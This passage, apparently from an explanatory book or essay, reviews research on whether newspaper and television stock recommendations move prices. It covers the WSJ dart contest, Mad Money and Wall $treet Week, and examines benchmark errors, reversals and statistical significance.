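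4.0 − 2.0 − 2.1 ≈ 0%

A scorer who started from the previous close would have recorded a gain of almost 2% on the same picks.

*Price Pressure*, by the economist Bing Liang (1999; not the Liang of the dart comparison), studied 208 picks from 1990 to 1994 and found that the whole two-day jump reversed within 15 days. Investors who followed the experts lost 3.8% over six months, adjusted for risk. Malkiel himself also studied the contest, in Metcalf and Malkiel (1994), which examined 120 picks from 1990 to 1992. Schuster lists that paper among seven studies that attribute the jump to naive buying and little or none of it to information.

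That count makes the evidence sound stronger than it is. All seven studies used rounds held between 1988 and 1994, and many examined the same picks, so they are not independent. Barber and Loeffler thought the picks did contain some information. Schuster's own table lists a gain of 4.66% after six months for another of the seven, by Martin and Ghani.

Dealers charge buyers a little more than they pay sellers, and part of that gap protects them against customers who know something they don't. Greene and Smart (1999), in *Liquidity Provision and Noise Trading*, found that when the column recommended a stock, trading rose to more than twice its normal level, yet this protective part of the gap shrank. That is a good reason to think the extra orders came from readers with no special knowledge, and it doesn't depend on any estimate of the stock's normal return. But the expert's pick could still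 have been good, since uninformed people can follow informed advice.

Greene and Smart also found that the abnormal returns were temporary. According to Schuster, nearly all of the gain came within the first hour of trading, so readers who bought later were probably too late.

In *Clientele Trading in Response to Published Information*, Pruitt, Van Ness and Van Ness (2000) used New York Stock Exchange transaction records and found that different groups of investors reacted very differently to the same columns.

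### Did the benchmark create the reversal?

Albert and Smaby disagree with most of this. They found no significant reversal once they estimated the benchmark from data after publication, which avoids mistaking the end of a stock's good run for a reversal.

The six-month figures in the table above probably contain that mistake. Liang and colleagues estimated normal returns from 250 trading days ending about six months before publication. The experts' picks then fell from 3.66% above their benchmark to 9.22% below it. Fading price pressure can reverse only the rise it caused, which here is at most 3.66 points, so something else must explain the other nine points. The dart stocks, which were picked without regard to past returns, show no such decline.

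Liang and colleagues themselves read the decline as investors correcting an overreaction. But suppose that by the end of the first month the pressure had gone, and that everything after that was benchmark error. Between day 21 and day 125 the experts' picks lost 10.1 points in 104 trading days, or about 0.097 points a day. Adding that back gives:

after two days: 3.66 + 2 × 0.097 ≈ 3.9%

after one month: 0.89 + 22 × 0.097 ≈ 3.0%

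The one-month reversal shrinks from almost three points to less than one, well within the margin of error. This crude version of Albert and Smaby's analysis reproduces their result from data that seemed to show the opposite.

If the correction's assumption is wrong and the experts' favourites really did do badly in the months after publication, the correction hides a real loss. Walker and Hatfield report that, by the contest's own results, the experts' picks had gained an average of 8.1% per round by March 1995, against 3.8% for the Dow. This gives some reason to doubt that the favourites did so badly, but the figures cover a different set of rounds and are not adjusted for risk.

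Walker and Hatfield also point out that Barber and Loeffler did not test their benchmark for this bias. An error as large as the one in *USA Today*'s "strong buy" stocks would account for almost 1.7 of the 2.08 points the picks lost, so most of the reversal could be an artefact.

Faster reversals are harder to explain as benchmark errors. Allen and Awang-Damit give daily figures for 90 picks from 1990 and 1991. On average, the stocks gained about 3.9% in the first two days and lost about 4.2% in the next 19. To produce that loss, the benchmark would have to be wrong by 0.22% a day, more than three times the error in the "strong buy" stocks. The picks would have had to beat the market by about 22% during the 100 or so trading days used for the estimate. A few stocks do that, but a group of 90 is unlikely to average that much.

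The size of the reversal remains uncertain, and the six-month losses are the least trustworthy part of it. This contest doesn't justify concluding that I = 0 or that P = 0. The dealers' behaviour and the speed of the decline both point to substantial price pressure.

### Returning winners and newcomers

The newspaper invited its winners back, so Allen and Awang-Damit could also test whether a stock jumps more when the person who picked it has a good record. They compared 37 picks by returning winners with 53 by newcomers. On the day of publication, the winners' picks had an average abnormal return of 3.28%, and the newcomers' picks 2.60%. Trading that day was about 2.5 times its normal level for the winners' stocks and a little under twice for the newcomers'. The next day it was about 2.1 times normal for both.

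The difference in returns is smaller than it sounds. The significance levels that Allen and Awang-Damit report imply a standard error of about 0.51 points for the winners' daily average and 0.45 for the newcomers'. For the gap between them, that gives:

√(0.51² + 0.45²) ≈ 0.68 percentage points

The gap itself is 0.68 points, exactly one standard error, so chance alone could easily have produced it.

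They also tested whether the winners' jump depended on how well they had done in the previous round:

jump = 2.17% + 0.031 × previous return

A new pick would jump about 3.7% if the winner's last stock had gained 50%, compared with 2.5% if it had gained 10%. But previous returns explained less than 5% of the variation in the jumps. Allen and Awang-Damit call the relationship significant at the 10% level, but with 37 picks that is true only for a one-sided test.

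On its own this would be thin evidence for an effect of reputation, but larger samples give it some support. Greene and Smart studied 199 picks and found that the temporary returns were especially large for analysts with successful contest records. Liang also found that the jump was related to the experts' records, and Albert and Smaby found a difference between returning analysts and newcomers. The samples overlap, but the bigger jump for past winners is probably real. This link between record and price is necessary for a commentator's following to grow from the price rises it causes.

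What the bigger jump means is less clear. Albert and Smaby suggest that the market was following analysts who might really be better, which would make it an information effect. But six months of one stock's returns is a poor test of an analyst. Suppose one expert's picks truly beat another's by four points every six months, which would be an extraordinary edge. With a standard deviation of 28% for each stock, the better expert would come out ahead in a single round only slightly more often than not:

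Φ(4 ÷ (28 × √2)) ≈ 54%

After each contest, the top two of the four experts returned for the next one, however small their lead over the other two. Readers who took their return as proof of skill were mostly responding to luck.

The later returns fit this reading. Allen and Awang-Damit's daily figures, added up from the day of publication, put the winners' picks about 1.2% below their benchmark after 20 trading days and the newcomers' picks about 0.25% above it. Neither figure is distinguishable from zero, but there is no sign that the winners' larger jump lasted any better.

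The winners' stocks had also gained about 2.6% in the 20 trading days before publication, compared with 0.4% for the newcomers' stocks. Allen and Awang-Damit suspect that some analysts told their own clients first. If they did, the jump on publication day understates the total effect of the winners' recommendations. However, Liang and colleagues found no significant pattern before publication in the experts' picks as a whole.

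The stocks themselves could also explain why returning winners' picks jumped more. While the market was rising, experts who chose risky stocks were more likely to finish in the top two and return six months later with another risky stock. If risky stocks jump more no matter who names them, returning winners' picks would jump more even if no reader remembered who had won.

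## Did the broadcast itself move the price? Evidence from Mad Money

Researchers can test whether publishing a pick moved the price much more directly with television than with newspapers. A television programme starts at a fixed time and ratings companies estimate its audience, whereas nobody knows when a newspaper's readers reached the stock column or how many of them read it. The best-known television example is *Mad Money*.

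### An evening show with clear advice

Jim Cramer, a former hedge fund manager, has hosted *Mad Money* on CNBC since March 2005. He shouts, wears costumes, breaks props and plays sound effects. He explains some of his picks at length. In the Lightning Round, viewers phone in to ask about stocks they have chosen, and he answers on the spot.

The show suits this question mainly because it airs at 6 PM, between one day's closing price and the next day's opening price. Cramer also usually says plainly whether to buy or sell. His viewers seem to be mostly amateurs. In *Impact Of Mad Money Stock Recommendations*, Karniouchina, Moore and Cooney (2009) report interviews with mutual fund managers. Several of the managers occasionally watched the show, but none traded on its suggestions.

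### How far prices jumped overnight

The 2009 working paper by Engelberg and colleagues covers 391 first-time "buy" recommendations that Cramer made between 16 November 2005 and 23 June 2006. They took the picks from two websites that tracked the show and kept only those that appeared on both, because Cramer can be ambiguous. He sometimes says only that he likes a stock, or tells viewers to wait three days before buying.

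The abnormal overnight return averaged 3.38% across the 331 picks for which it could be calculated. From the smallest companies to the largest, the five size groups averaged 6.69%, 3.43%, 1.88%, 1.16% and 0.67%. The smallest companies account for almost two-thirds of the overall average.

The jump added an average of $56 million to a company's market value overnight. Viewers could have caused it by spending far less than that, because a few trades at a higher price raise the value of every share. The 6 PM broadcast had an average audience of 213,000. If 1% of them spent $2,000 each on the same stock, they would place about $4.3 million of orders, more than four times the usual daily volume for a stock that trades $1 million a day.

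The size of the jump changed as the study grew. The first draft, from March 2006, used 246 picks from the previous summer and autumn, according to CXO Advisory's *Jim Cramer’s Mad, Mad, Mad, Mad Market?*. Dakken's *Booyah! An Analysis of Mad Money Stock Recommendations* cites a 2010 version with 826 picks and an average abnormal overnight return of about 2.4%. The final article by Engelberg and colleagues, published in *Management Science* in 2012, again describes large overnight returns that later reversed, most strongly among small, illiquid stocks. The detailed figures below come from the 2009 working paper.

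### What happened between four o'clock and seven

An overnight jump could have begun before the show. Companies often announce news in the late afternoon, and CNBC usually tapes *Mad Money* before it airs, which gives the crew a chance to trade on what they hear. Engelberg and colleagues therefore recorded trading prices every half hour on an electronic network that stays open after the exchange closes, and compared each one with the last price before 6 PM.

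Prices barely moved before the show, even while Cramer was taping it. They rose during the broadcast, from 6 to 7 PM, with by far the largest gains in small companies. Trading was close to normal before the show and unusually heavy during it. Trading stayed heavy after 7 PM, but prices were flat by then.

If afternoon news or trading by the crew had caused most of the jump, prices should have risen earlier. Engelberg and colleagues do mention a leak, reported by *Forbes*, in which a caller overheard Cramer recommend Syneron Medical and posted the tip on a Yahoo message board before the episode aired. But leaks were evidently too rare, or too little noticed, to affect the average much.

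Over a longer period, recommended stocks tend to rise before the broadcast. Karniouchina and colleagues examined more than 8,000 "buy" recommendations, including repeats, from November 2005 to July 2007. These stocks gained about 1% more than expected over the eleven trading days ending on the day of the show. To test whether leaks were responsible, they took a random sample of 250 picks and excluded companies with an announcement around that time, such as an earnings report or a merger. The remaining 63 stocks did not rise significantly beforehand, but they gained 0.90% the day after the show. Most of the earlier rise seems to come from news that drew Cramer or his callers to the stock.

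Interviews with chief executives may be an exception. Their companies' shares rose 0.74% on the day of the show, before it aired. Karniouchina and colleagues suggest that word of the visit got out, or that Cramer invited executives whose companies were already in the news.

Later data show what viewers did during the broadcast. Kryzanowski and Rouhghalandari measured activity between 6 PM and 8 PM, when the exchange is closed and the US securities regulator releases no new company filings. After a guest interview, people looked up the company's existing filings 47% more often than usual and posted about the company on Stocktwits more than four times as often. The next day, the number of people holding the stock on Robinhood, a commission-free trading app popular with young and first-time investors, rose by 1.6%, but the increase disappeared within ten days.

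The journal's plain-language summary of the 2012 article, in *Management Insights*, advises viewers to "be quick in order to beat the crowd". The after-hours prices suggest that viewers would have had to buy while Cramer was still talking, because the jump was over by the time the show ended.

### Which viewers mattered

If viewers' orders cause the price jump, the jump should be bigger when more people with money to invest are watching. Nielsen, which measures American television audiences, estimated the income of the households watching each episode. Engelberg and colleagues counted households earning more than $60,000 a year as high-income. An average of about 141,000 such households watched each episode, with a standard deviation of about 34,000.

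One standard deviation more high-income households went with an overnight return more than 0.8 percentage points higher. The number of lower-income households made no detectable difference. Extending that line down to an audience with no high-income households would reduce the jump by about:

(141 ÷ 34) × 0.8 ≈ 3.3 percentage points

That is almost all of the 3.38% average. The calculation is crude, because no episode had anywhere near so few viewers and the 0.8 is uncertain, but the result is about what we would expect if the audience caused the entire jump.

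The number of lower-income viewers helps test whether exciting markets explain both the larger audiences and the larger price jumps. Excitement should attract some lower-income viewers too, but their numbers were unrelated to the jumps. The test is imperfect because people who own no shares have less reason to tune in when the market is exciting.

Karniouchina and colleagues found much weaker evidence using the total audience. Its size had no significant relation to the price jump for first-time picks and only a borderline one for repeats. Total audience is a poorer measure of buying power because it counts viewers with and without brokerage accounts equally. Still, their results alone don't show that audience size matters much.

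### Prepared picks and quick answers

Cramer prepares some recommendations before the show and makes others on the spot for callers, as in the Lightning Round. After allowing for company size, volatility and several other differences, Engelberg and colleagues found that Lightning Round picks jumped about 2.8 percentage points less than the prepared ones. Gutierrez and Stretcher's paper *Mad Money* (2014) also reported the largest price effects in the longer segments.

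Both explanations of the jump predict this. A prepared pick may contain more research, but a long, enthusiastic speech may also persuade more people to buy, whether or not the research is any good.

The number of picks on the same evening is more revealing. Each additional prepared pick reduced the jump in the others by about half a percentage point, as we would expect if viewers have a limited amount to invest and divide it among the stocks they hear about. The pattern is harder to explain if the jump reflects information, because recommending a second company doesn't make what Cramer has learned about the first less true. Information could still explain it, though, since he may spend less time on each stock when he has several to discuss, and viewers may take in less about each.

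### What made viewers respond

Karniouchina and colleagues, who are marketing researchers, treated each recommendation like an advertisement. On the next trading day, the picks had an average abnormal return of 0.50%, and trading volume was about 73% above normal. The 1,069 picks that appeared for the first time in their data gained 1.42%, compared with only 0.36% for repeats. Since their data begin eight months after the show did, some of those "first-time" picks were repeats, so the gain for true first-time picks was probably higher than 1.42%.

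| Part of the show | Number of picks | Next-day abnormal return |
|---|---|---|
| Opening segment | 704 | 1.23% |
| Main segment | 1,663 | 1.07% |
| Interview with a chief executive | 132 | 0.99% |
| Closing segment | 689 | 0.54% |
| Lightning Round | 4,807 | 0.20% |
| Sudden Death (a second quick round) | 261 | 0.15% |

Well over half of the picks came from the Lightning Round and hardly moved, so the average for the whole show is a poor measure of how the stocks Cramer promoted hardest moved.

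The amount of attention Cramer gave a stock explains most of the differences in the table. An independent website that summarised each episode labelled some picks "Special Mention" because he had discussed them in detail. First-time picks with this label jumped 2.3 percentage points more than those without it. Once Karniouchina and colleagues controlled for the label, the part of the show in which a pick appeared no longer made a difference.

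The first stock in a segment also jumped more than the others, by 1.4 points if it was a first-time pick and 0.4 points if it was a repeat. Advertising researchers have similarly found that viewers remember the first commercial in a block better than those in the middle. But Cramer may start with his best ideas, so the larger jump isn't clear evidence that viewers respond to the order itself.

First-time picks with low share prices jumped further, even after Karniouchina and colleagues allowed for the company's total market value. They think viewers were looking for bargains, though a low share price alone doesn't make a stock a bargain. Ten shares at $10 cost the same as one at $100, and a company can change its share price by splitting its shares. Low-priced shares also tend to be volatile and expensive to trade, which could account for part of the difference.

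Viewers also responded to Cramer's record. A repeat recommendation raised the price more if his previous call on the same stock had done well, especially if he was now reversing that call. This is another way a commentator's apparent success strengthens the next announcement effect, but it is a small one, since all the factors in the analysis together explained only about 6% of the variation in the price jumps after repeat recommendations.

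The response to first-time picks weakened between 2005 and 2007. Viewers may have learned that the gains didn't last. But Cramer was also recommending more stocks in each episode by then, which left less time for each.

### Betting against the viewers

Some traders apparently thought the jumps were too large. For 175 recommended stocks on the New York Stock Exchange, Engelberg and colleagues found that short sales rose from 2.5 per thousand shares outstanding on the day of the recommendation to 4.2 the next day. Heavier trading alone would be expected to raise short sales somewhat, and dealers may sell short briefly to fill customers' orders. But the increase was larger for stocks with no other news, whose prices later fell back most, and that looks more like deliberate betting on a reversal.

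Borrowing the shares also became more expensive. Engelberg and colleagues compared the average borrowing cost in the ten days before a recommendation with the ten days after. For the fifth of picks with the largest jumps, the cost rose by about 0.53 percentage points more than for the middle fifth. (Their written definition of the change subtracts the later cost from the earlier one, which would make this a fall, but they interpret it as a rise throughout.)

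They argue that this cost helps explain why short sellers didn't eliminate the jump. However, lenders normally quote such fees per year. If these figures are annual percentages, the additional cost of a position held for 30 trading days is only:

0.53% × 30 ÷ 252 ≈ 0.06%

Someone who shorted the smallest companies after the jump and bought the shares back 30 trading days later would have made more than 4.6% before costs. An extra fee of 0.06% would deter hardly anyone. The risk of further price rises, the gap between buying and selling prices, and a shortage of shares to borrow are more convincing obstacles.

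### How much of the jump lasted

The average cumulative abnormal return, measured from the last close before the show, was a little over 3% two days after the recommendation and below 2% by day 19.

In a 2007 draft of the study, as Karniouchina and colleagues describe it, the same number of picks, 391, rose 2.86% on the day after the show and lost the whole gain within several trading days. Engelberg and colleagues explain in a footnote to the 2009 paper that they had originally estimated expected returns using data from before the recommendation, which exaggerated the reversal, as it did for the "strong buy" stocks in *USA Today*.

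The new benchmark doesn't allow for momentum, and Cramer favoured recent winners, so the true reversal may be somewhat larger than the one in the 2009 paper.

The larger sample has the same problem, because Karniouchina and colleagues also estimated expected returns from the period before the recommendation. The picks in their sample lost 1.49% between day 2 and day 20, three times as much as they had gained on day 1. Price pressure from the broadcast can't explain a fall that large. Fading pressure should also have made the decline slow down, but the picks lost 0.71 points in the first nine of those days and 0.76 points in the next ten.

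If the loss in the last ten days was entirely benchmark error, subtracting the same daily amount from the first nine days' loss leaves almost no reversal. But Karniouchina and colleagues also report a loss of 4.74% over six months, or about 0.04 points a day. If that slower decline is the benchmark error instead, the picks lost about 0.8 points by day 20 after the correction, more than the 0.50% jump. Even with 8,000 picks, the size of the reversal depends on which correction is right.

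The earlier comparison between picks with and without other company news avoids some of this difficulty, because both groups share the same kind of benchmark. By day 50, the initial jump had shrunk from 3.8% to 1.1% for picks without other news, but had grown slightly from 2.0% to 2.7% for picks with news.

If buying pressure causes the jump, viewers in the first group's case were reacting only to Cramer, so most of the gain would disappear once they stopped buying. Part of the second group's first-day gain would be a response to real news, which is why that part stayed.

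The second group kept rising, which could support the information view. Investors may have been slow to appreciate the news, and Cramer may have been good at spotting the companies where this happened. Crediting him for that would require comparing his picks with companies that had similar news but that he didn't recommend. The effect of his own research should also be easiest to see when there is no other news, but those picks lost most of their gain.

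The difference between the groups is not as solid as it looks. After the first day, one group lost 2.7 points and the other gained 0.7, a gap of 3.4 points. With the daily swings of 2.5% used in earlier examples, and 173 picks in one group and 160 in the other, the standard error of that gap is about:

2.5% × √49 × √(1/173 + 1/160) ≈ 1.9 percentage points

The gap is therefore about 1.8 standard errors, which falls just short of the usual threshold for significance.

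### Returns with and without the first night

The alphas given earlier were for picks without other news, held for 50 days. Engelberg and colleagues also estimated alphas for all the picks and for longer holding periods. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Picks | Holding period | Monthly alpha including the first night | Monthly alpha without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50 days | 0.5% (0.8) | −1.0% (0.7) |
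| All | 100 days | 0.5% (0.7) | −0.9% (0.6) |
| All | 250 days | 0.1% (0.4) | −0.6% (0.4) |
| No other news | 50 days | 0.9% (0.9) | −1.1% (0.3) |
| No other news | 100 days | 0.7% (1.2) | −1.2% (0.5) |
| No other news | 250 days | 0.6% (0.5) | −0.3% (0.4) |

Leaving out one day changes the sign of every alpha in the table. Only two of the twelve are statistically distinguishable from zero. Both are losses on picks without other news, which the portfolio bought after the jump and held for 50 or 100 days.

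These portfolios cover only 11 to 20 months, and other estimates in the same analysis show how unreliable results from such a short period are. For the picks without news held for 50 days, the portfolio that includes the first night seems to move 1.53% for every 1% move in the market, while the one that starts a day later seems to move only 0.94%. The two hold nearly the same stocks on nearly the same days, so their true sensitivity to the market must be almost identical. Engelberg and colleagues reasonably conclude that there is little evidence of skill, but a modest amount could easily go undetected in so short a record.

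### CNBC reports while the market was open

Viewers of *Mad Money* have all night to think about a pick before the exchange opens. In *Market efficiency in real time*, Busse and Green (2002) studied two CNBC segments, Morning Call and Midday Call, that reported analysts' views on individual stocks during trading hours, when viewers could trade immediately.

Prices reacted within seconds of the first mention, and the response to positive reports was complete within a minute. Trading intensity doubled in that minute. Buyers started more of the trades after positive reports, and sellers more after negative ones. According to the abstract of the study in Alpha Architect's *Market Efficiency in Real-Time* (2011), traders who acted within 15 seconds made small but significant profits.

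The selling contrasts with the weak price effects of *Mad Money*'s "sell" recommendations. People who can place an order within seconds of hearing a report are probably active traders, who are more likely to own the stock already or know how to sell it short. Viewers of a daytime market report may therefore respond to bad news in a way that most of Cramer's evening viewers can't.

The analysts' opinions may well have been informative, but such a fast response doesn't prove that the market was efficiently absorbing information. The prices of Cramer's picks also stopped rising within an hour, but they lost about a third of that gain over the next few weeks.

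## Do televised picks beat the market once the first jump is left out?

Most viewers of *Mad Money* buy after the first jump, so their returns depend on how the stock does from then on. Those later returns are also a better guide to a commentator's skill than the jump itself. Economists have tracked them for picks from two American programmes, and their findings don't all agree.

### Friday evenings with Louis Rukeyser

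*Wall $treet Week* started on the public broadcaster PBS in 1970. On Friday evenings its host, Louis Rukeyser, talked to regular panelists and special guests about the stocks they recommended. Viewers then had a weekend to think before the exchange reopened.

The first jump hardly changed over 14 years. Schuster reports that Pari (1987) found an average abnormal return of 0.66% on the next trading day for 349 picks from 1983 and 1984. Beltz and Jennings (1997), in *"Wall Street Week with Louis Rukheyser" Recommendations*, found 0.52% for 734 picks from 1990 to 1992, and Ferreira and Smith (2003), in *"Wall $treet Week"*, found 0.65% for picks from 1997. With the daily swings of 2.5% used in earlier examples, even a 0.65% jump would give a panelist who knew nothing a one-day hit rate of Φ(0.65 ÷ 2.5), or about 60%.

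The picks Pari studied lost their gain a day later. After 12 months they had risen 8.95%, while the market had risen 13.05%, a gap of 4.1 points. Schuster also lists a cumulative abnormal return of −7.23% for the same year. The other 3.1 points must come from how Pari estimated the stocks' expected returns, so how badly the panelists did depends on the benchmark.

Beltz and Jennings's picks had a cumulative abnormal return of −1.03% after six months. Schuster describes them as far behind the market by then, but that is too harsh. If one stock's six-month return has a standard deviation of 28%, the average of 734 independent picks has a standard error of:

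28% ÷ √734 ≈ 1.0 percentage point

The panelists were therefore about one standard error below average, which is no evidence of anything.

Beltz and Jennings also tested whether viewers could tell good picks from bad ones. If viewers could, trading should have risen most in the stocks that went on to do best. Beltz and Jennings found little correlation between the extra trading after the show and the stock's performance over the next six months. Some panelists did better than others, but the audience didn't favour their picks. This makes the size of the first response a less reliable measure of how much information a pick contained.

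### The panelists of 1997

Ferreira and Smith count three earlier studies of the programme, the third by Griffin, Jones and Zmijewski (1995). Those studies generally found a rise on the first trading day and mixed results after that. Ferreira and Smith thought part of the problem was the method, since comparing single stocks with an index over a long period can bias the result. So they compared each recommended company with one of similar size in the same industry, then repeated the comparison with companies that also had a similar ratio of book value to market value.

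Ferreira and Smith found that the stocks the panelists recommended were ahead of the matched companies after each of the next eight quarters. In the first comparison, the lead was statistically significant in four of those quarters. Measured from the end of the first trading day, the lead was about 9% after one year and 16% after two. They concluded that the recommendations contained significant information.

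This is the strongest result for commentators in any study of either programme. The announcement effect can't easily explain it, because fading price pressure should lower the later returns. The 1997 panelists may have been good at picking stocks.

There are several reasons not to build much on it, though. The eight quarters are not eight separate successes, because each result is a running total from the same starting point, and a group of stocks that gets well ahead in the first year will often still be ahead in the second. A few guests also did spectacularly well. Of the 41 special guests, 5 made picks that beat their matched companies by more than 100% over two years. If every guest counts equally, those five alone add at least 12 points to the guests' average:

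5 × 100% ÷ 41 ≈ 12%

If the guests as a group were 16% ahead, the other 36 averaged about 4% at most.

All the picks also come from one year, so they rose and fell together more than picks spread over a decade would. Suppose there were about 245 of them, the yearly average in Beltz and Jennings's sample. A stock's two-year abnormal return has a standard deviation of about 56% (2.5% × √504). With a correlation of 0.02 between picks, the low end of the range in the earlier discussion of sample size, the standard error of the average is:

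56% ÷ √245 × √(1 + 244 × 0.02) ≈ 8.7 percentage points

A lead of 16% is then about 1.8 standard errors, and the one-year lead of 9% is about 1.5. Momentum could also explain some of the lead, because Ferreira and Smith didn't match companies on their past returns.

Compared with the two earlier samples, the 1997 result looks most like one good year. But nobody has shown that it was luck, and it contradicts any blanket claim that televised picks never beat the market.

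### A gain that has gone by the morning

Most studies of *Mad Money* cover the show's first few years. Neumann and Kenny (2007), in *Does Mad Money make the market go mad*, studied 127 "buy" recommendations from July to September 2005. According to Dakken, the picks' average abnormal return on the next trading day was between 1.00% and 1.09%, depending on the benchmark, and most of it came between the previous day's close and the morning's open.

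Lim and Rosario used a far larger sample, 10,589 recommendations of 2,074 companies between June 2005 and December 2006. LeCompte reports in *Jim Cramer's Gaps and Reversals* that stocks Cramer himself chose to recommend gained 1.56% more the next day than companies of similar size. Essentially all of the one-day return came overnight. Dakken adds that the overnight return was larger than the return for the whole day, so the average viewer who bought at the open was behind by the close.

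The later results below include the first jump if they start from "publication" and leave it out if they start from the "next close".

| Study | Picks from | First-day effect | Later result | Starts from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pari | 1983–84 | +0.66% | −7.23% after a year | Publication |
| Beltz and Jennings | 1990–92 | +0.52% | −1.03% after six months | Publication |
| Ferreira and Smith | 1997 | +0.65% | About +9% after a year | Next close |
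| Neumann and Kenny | July–Sept 2005 | About +1.1% | Most of the gain gone by the open | Publication |
| Lim and Rosario (Cramer's own choices) | 2005–06 | +1.56% | About +1% after six months | Publication |
| Keasler and McNeil | 13 months | Peak in first two days | Mostly reversed after 25 trading days | Publication |
| Bolster and colleagues | 2005–08 | +1.88% | −2.1% by day 30 | Next close |
| Kryzanowski and Rouhghalandari (featured stocks) | 2006–20 | +0.86% | −0.7% by day 20 | Next close |

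Most of the studies in the *Mad Money* rows include shows from 2005 and 2006, so they often score the same picks. They are therefore better evidence of how much the method matters than of how many times researchers have independently confirmed the reversal.

### Six months later

Lim and Rosario report Cramer's best result. After six months, his own picks were about 1% ahead of companies of similar size. If that figure includes the first day's 1.56% jump, a viewer who bought at the next close was about half a percentage point behind, but either way the difference is close to zero.

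In Lim and Rosario's sample, small companies kept their first-day gain for the following month and went on rising over six months. Medium-sized companies drifted back down, and the largest hardly reacted. This is surprising because, if the jump in small companies were mostly price pressure, they should have fallen back furthest, as they did in the study by Engelberg and colleagues.

Momentum may explain part of this. Cramer's own choices had beaten companies of similar size by 3.24% in the 20 trading days before he recommended them, and Lim and Rosario didn't allow for that. Still, the result is some evidence that his small-company picks contained useful information.

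Stocks that callers asked about did worse, falling behind their benchmarks over six months whether Cramer said to buy or to sell. Callers tended to ask about stocks that had recently done well, and Lim and Rosario suggest that many of these were overvalued. A tally of every stock mentioned on the show therefore partly measures how well callers choose stocks.

Keasler and McNeil (2010) found no sign of long-run gains. Dakken reports that the recommended stocks trailed the market index by 7.1% over their 13-month study, before any adjustment for risk.

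Bolster and Trahan seemed to find the opposite in *Investing in Mad Money* (2009). They put one imaginary dollar into each stock when Cramer said to buy it and held the stock until he said to sell. According to LeCompte, in *Investing in Jim Cramer's Money Madness*, this portfolio gained 31.8% from July 2005 to the end of 2007, against 18.7% for the S&P 500. A fee of 1% on every trade cut the gain to 22.4%.

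The stocks rose 1.9% on the day after the show. If the portfolio bought at the close before each broadcast, a viewer who missed the jump would have paid 1.9% more for every stock, which is about the same as paying the 1% fee once to buy and again to sell. The higher price would eliminate most of the portfolio's lead over the index, and paying the fees as well would eliminate the rest.

The lead also came with more risk. The stocks were smaller than average and moved more than the market, which helped while prices were rising. *How Mad Is Mad Money?* (Bolster, Trahan and Venkateswaran, 2012) extended the record to the end of 2008, which brought in the financial crisis. Over the whole period, the portfolio lost 7.32% and the S&P 500 lost 8.72%, according to CBS News' *Jim Cramer still won't make you rich*.

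Those returns must be annual rates. The index had gained 18.7% by the end of 2007 and then lost about 38% in 2008, so it was down 27% overall, or almost 9% a year. Compounded over about three and a half years, Cramer's picks lost roughly 23%. They still beat the index, but by about four points instead of thirteen.

Bolster and colleagues adjusted the portfolio's returns for market risk, company size, value and momentum, and found that what remained was indistinguishable from zero over the full period. These four factors explained 98% of the variation in the portfolio's returns. An investor could have got nearly the same result from a mixture of index funds.

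### Stocks that had already risen

Cramer's "buy" picks had done well before he mentioned them. Their average abnormal return over the 30 days before the show was 3.6% in the 2009 paper and 3.9% in the 2012 paper, both about twice the jump on the day after the show. A scorer who measured from the start of those 30 days would credit Cramer with the whole rise, although about two-thirds of it came before he said anything.

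Some of that earlier rise reflects other people's research. Bolster and colleagues found an unusual number of new or changed analysts' ratings just before and after Cramer's recommendations. If an analyst upgrades a company on Tuesday and Cramer recommends it on Wednesday, the slow rise that often follows an upgrade will show up in Cramer's record.

The opposite can happen when the benchmark comes from the stock's own past, as in the largest study of the show. Kryzanowski and Rouhghalandari collected more than 48,000 recommendations and mentions from 2,968 episodes between 2006 and 2020. They left out any stock that the show had mentioned in the previous 20 days. That matters, because Apple alone came up 696 times, or about once every four episodes. Their table of average cumulative abnormal returns includes these results:

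| Type of pick | After 1 day | After 20 days | Change after the first day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Featured stocks, positive | +0.86% | +0.13% | −0.73 points |
| Interviews with executives | +0.60% | −0.95% | −1.55 points |
| Lightning Round and brief mentions, positive | +0.15% | −0.91% | −1.06 points |

Kryzanowski and Rouhghalandari interpret this as price pressure that fades. That is a natural interpretation for the featured stocks, which Cramer discussed at length, because their gain was almost gone by day 20. But fading pressure can't explain all of the fall in the stocks he mentioned only briefly, which rose 0.15% and then fell by more than a percentage point.

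The benchmark is again the likely cause of the decline. Kryzanowski and Rouhghalandari estimated each stock's normal return from a period ending 30 trading days before the show. About 40% of the featured and interviewed companies came from the fifth of stocks with the highest returns over the previous year, and those high returns inflate the benchmark. An error of 0.056% a day would account for the whole decline in the briefly mentioned stocks, and the error in *USA Today*'s "strong buy" stocks was larger.

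If the same error affected the featured stocks, it lowered their return by about 1.06 points over those 19 days. They fell by only 0.73 points, so their jump would not have reversed at all. This correction may be too large, because callers choose many of the briefly mentioned stocks, and Lim and Rosario found that callers' stocks really did perform badly. The margin of error is also wide. Kryzanowski and Rouhghalandari's figures imply a standard error of about 0.3 points for the featured stocks' 20-day return, before allowing for picks that move together.

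Under either reading, viewers gained little or nothing after the first day. Even with the full correction, the featured stocks beat their benchmark by only a third of a percentage point over the next 19 trading days, about one standard error.

The first jump also seems to have shrunk. It averaged 0.86% for featured stocks over the 15 years, roughly half the size found for the early years by Lim and Rosario and by Bolster and colleagues. The show may have had fewer viewers to move prices, since Hartley and Olson (2016) report in *Jim Cramer's 'Mad Money' Charitable Trust* that its ratings had fallen. Cramer had also moved towards bigger companies. Only 8% of the featured stocks came from the smallest fifth by size, compared with nearly a third of the early picks that Engelberg and colleagues studied.

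Dakken's own sample comes from the first half of 2016, when this change was well under way. It contains 111 featured "buy" recommendations of 87 companies, with an average market value of $81 billion. Over six months, these picks did better than similar companies that Cramer hadn't recommended, and better than picks from *Barron's* and a *Forbes* columnist. They almost exactly matched the S&P 500, which is about what one would expect from a list of very large American companies, many of them in the index.

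### Does "sell" advice last longer?

A viewer who owns a stock can act on a "sell" recommendation without borrowing shares. If the stock keeps falling after the first day, the advice is worth following even for someone who missed the first drop. Three groups of researchers measured whether such stocks keep falling, and their results disagree.

Bolster and colleagues found that the effect of "sell" recommendations lasts. The stocks lost 0.73% on the day the advice reached the market and a total of 3.11% by day 30, so an owner who sold at the first day's close avoided a further loss of about 2.4%. The earlier paper, whose data ended in 2007, found a further loss of 2.6%, so the 2008 crash doesn't explain the result.

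In Lim and Rosario's sample, the stocks that Cramer himself said to sell lost 0.88% on the first day and then slowly recovered part of the loss. The small companies among them fell for another two weeks before rebounding sharply. Buying those small companies at the next day's close would have earned more over the following month than buying the small companies he recommended.

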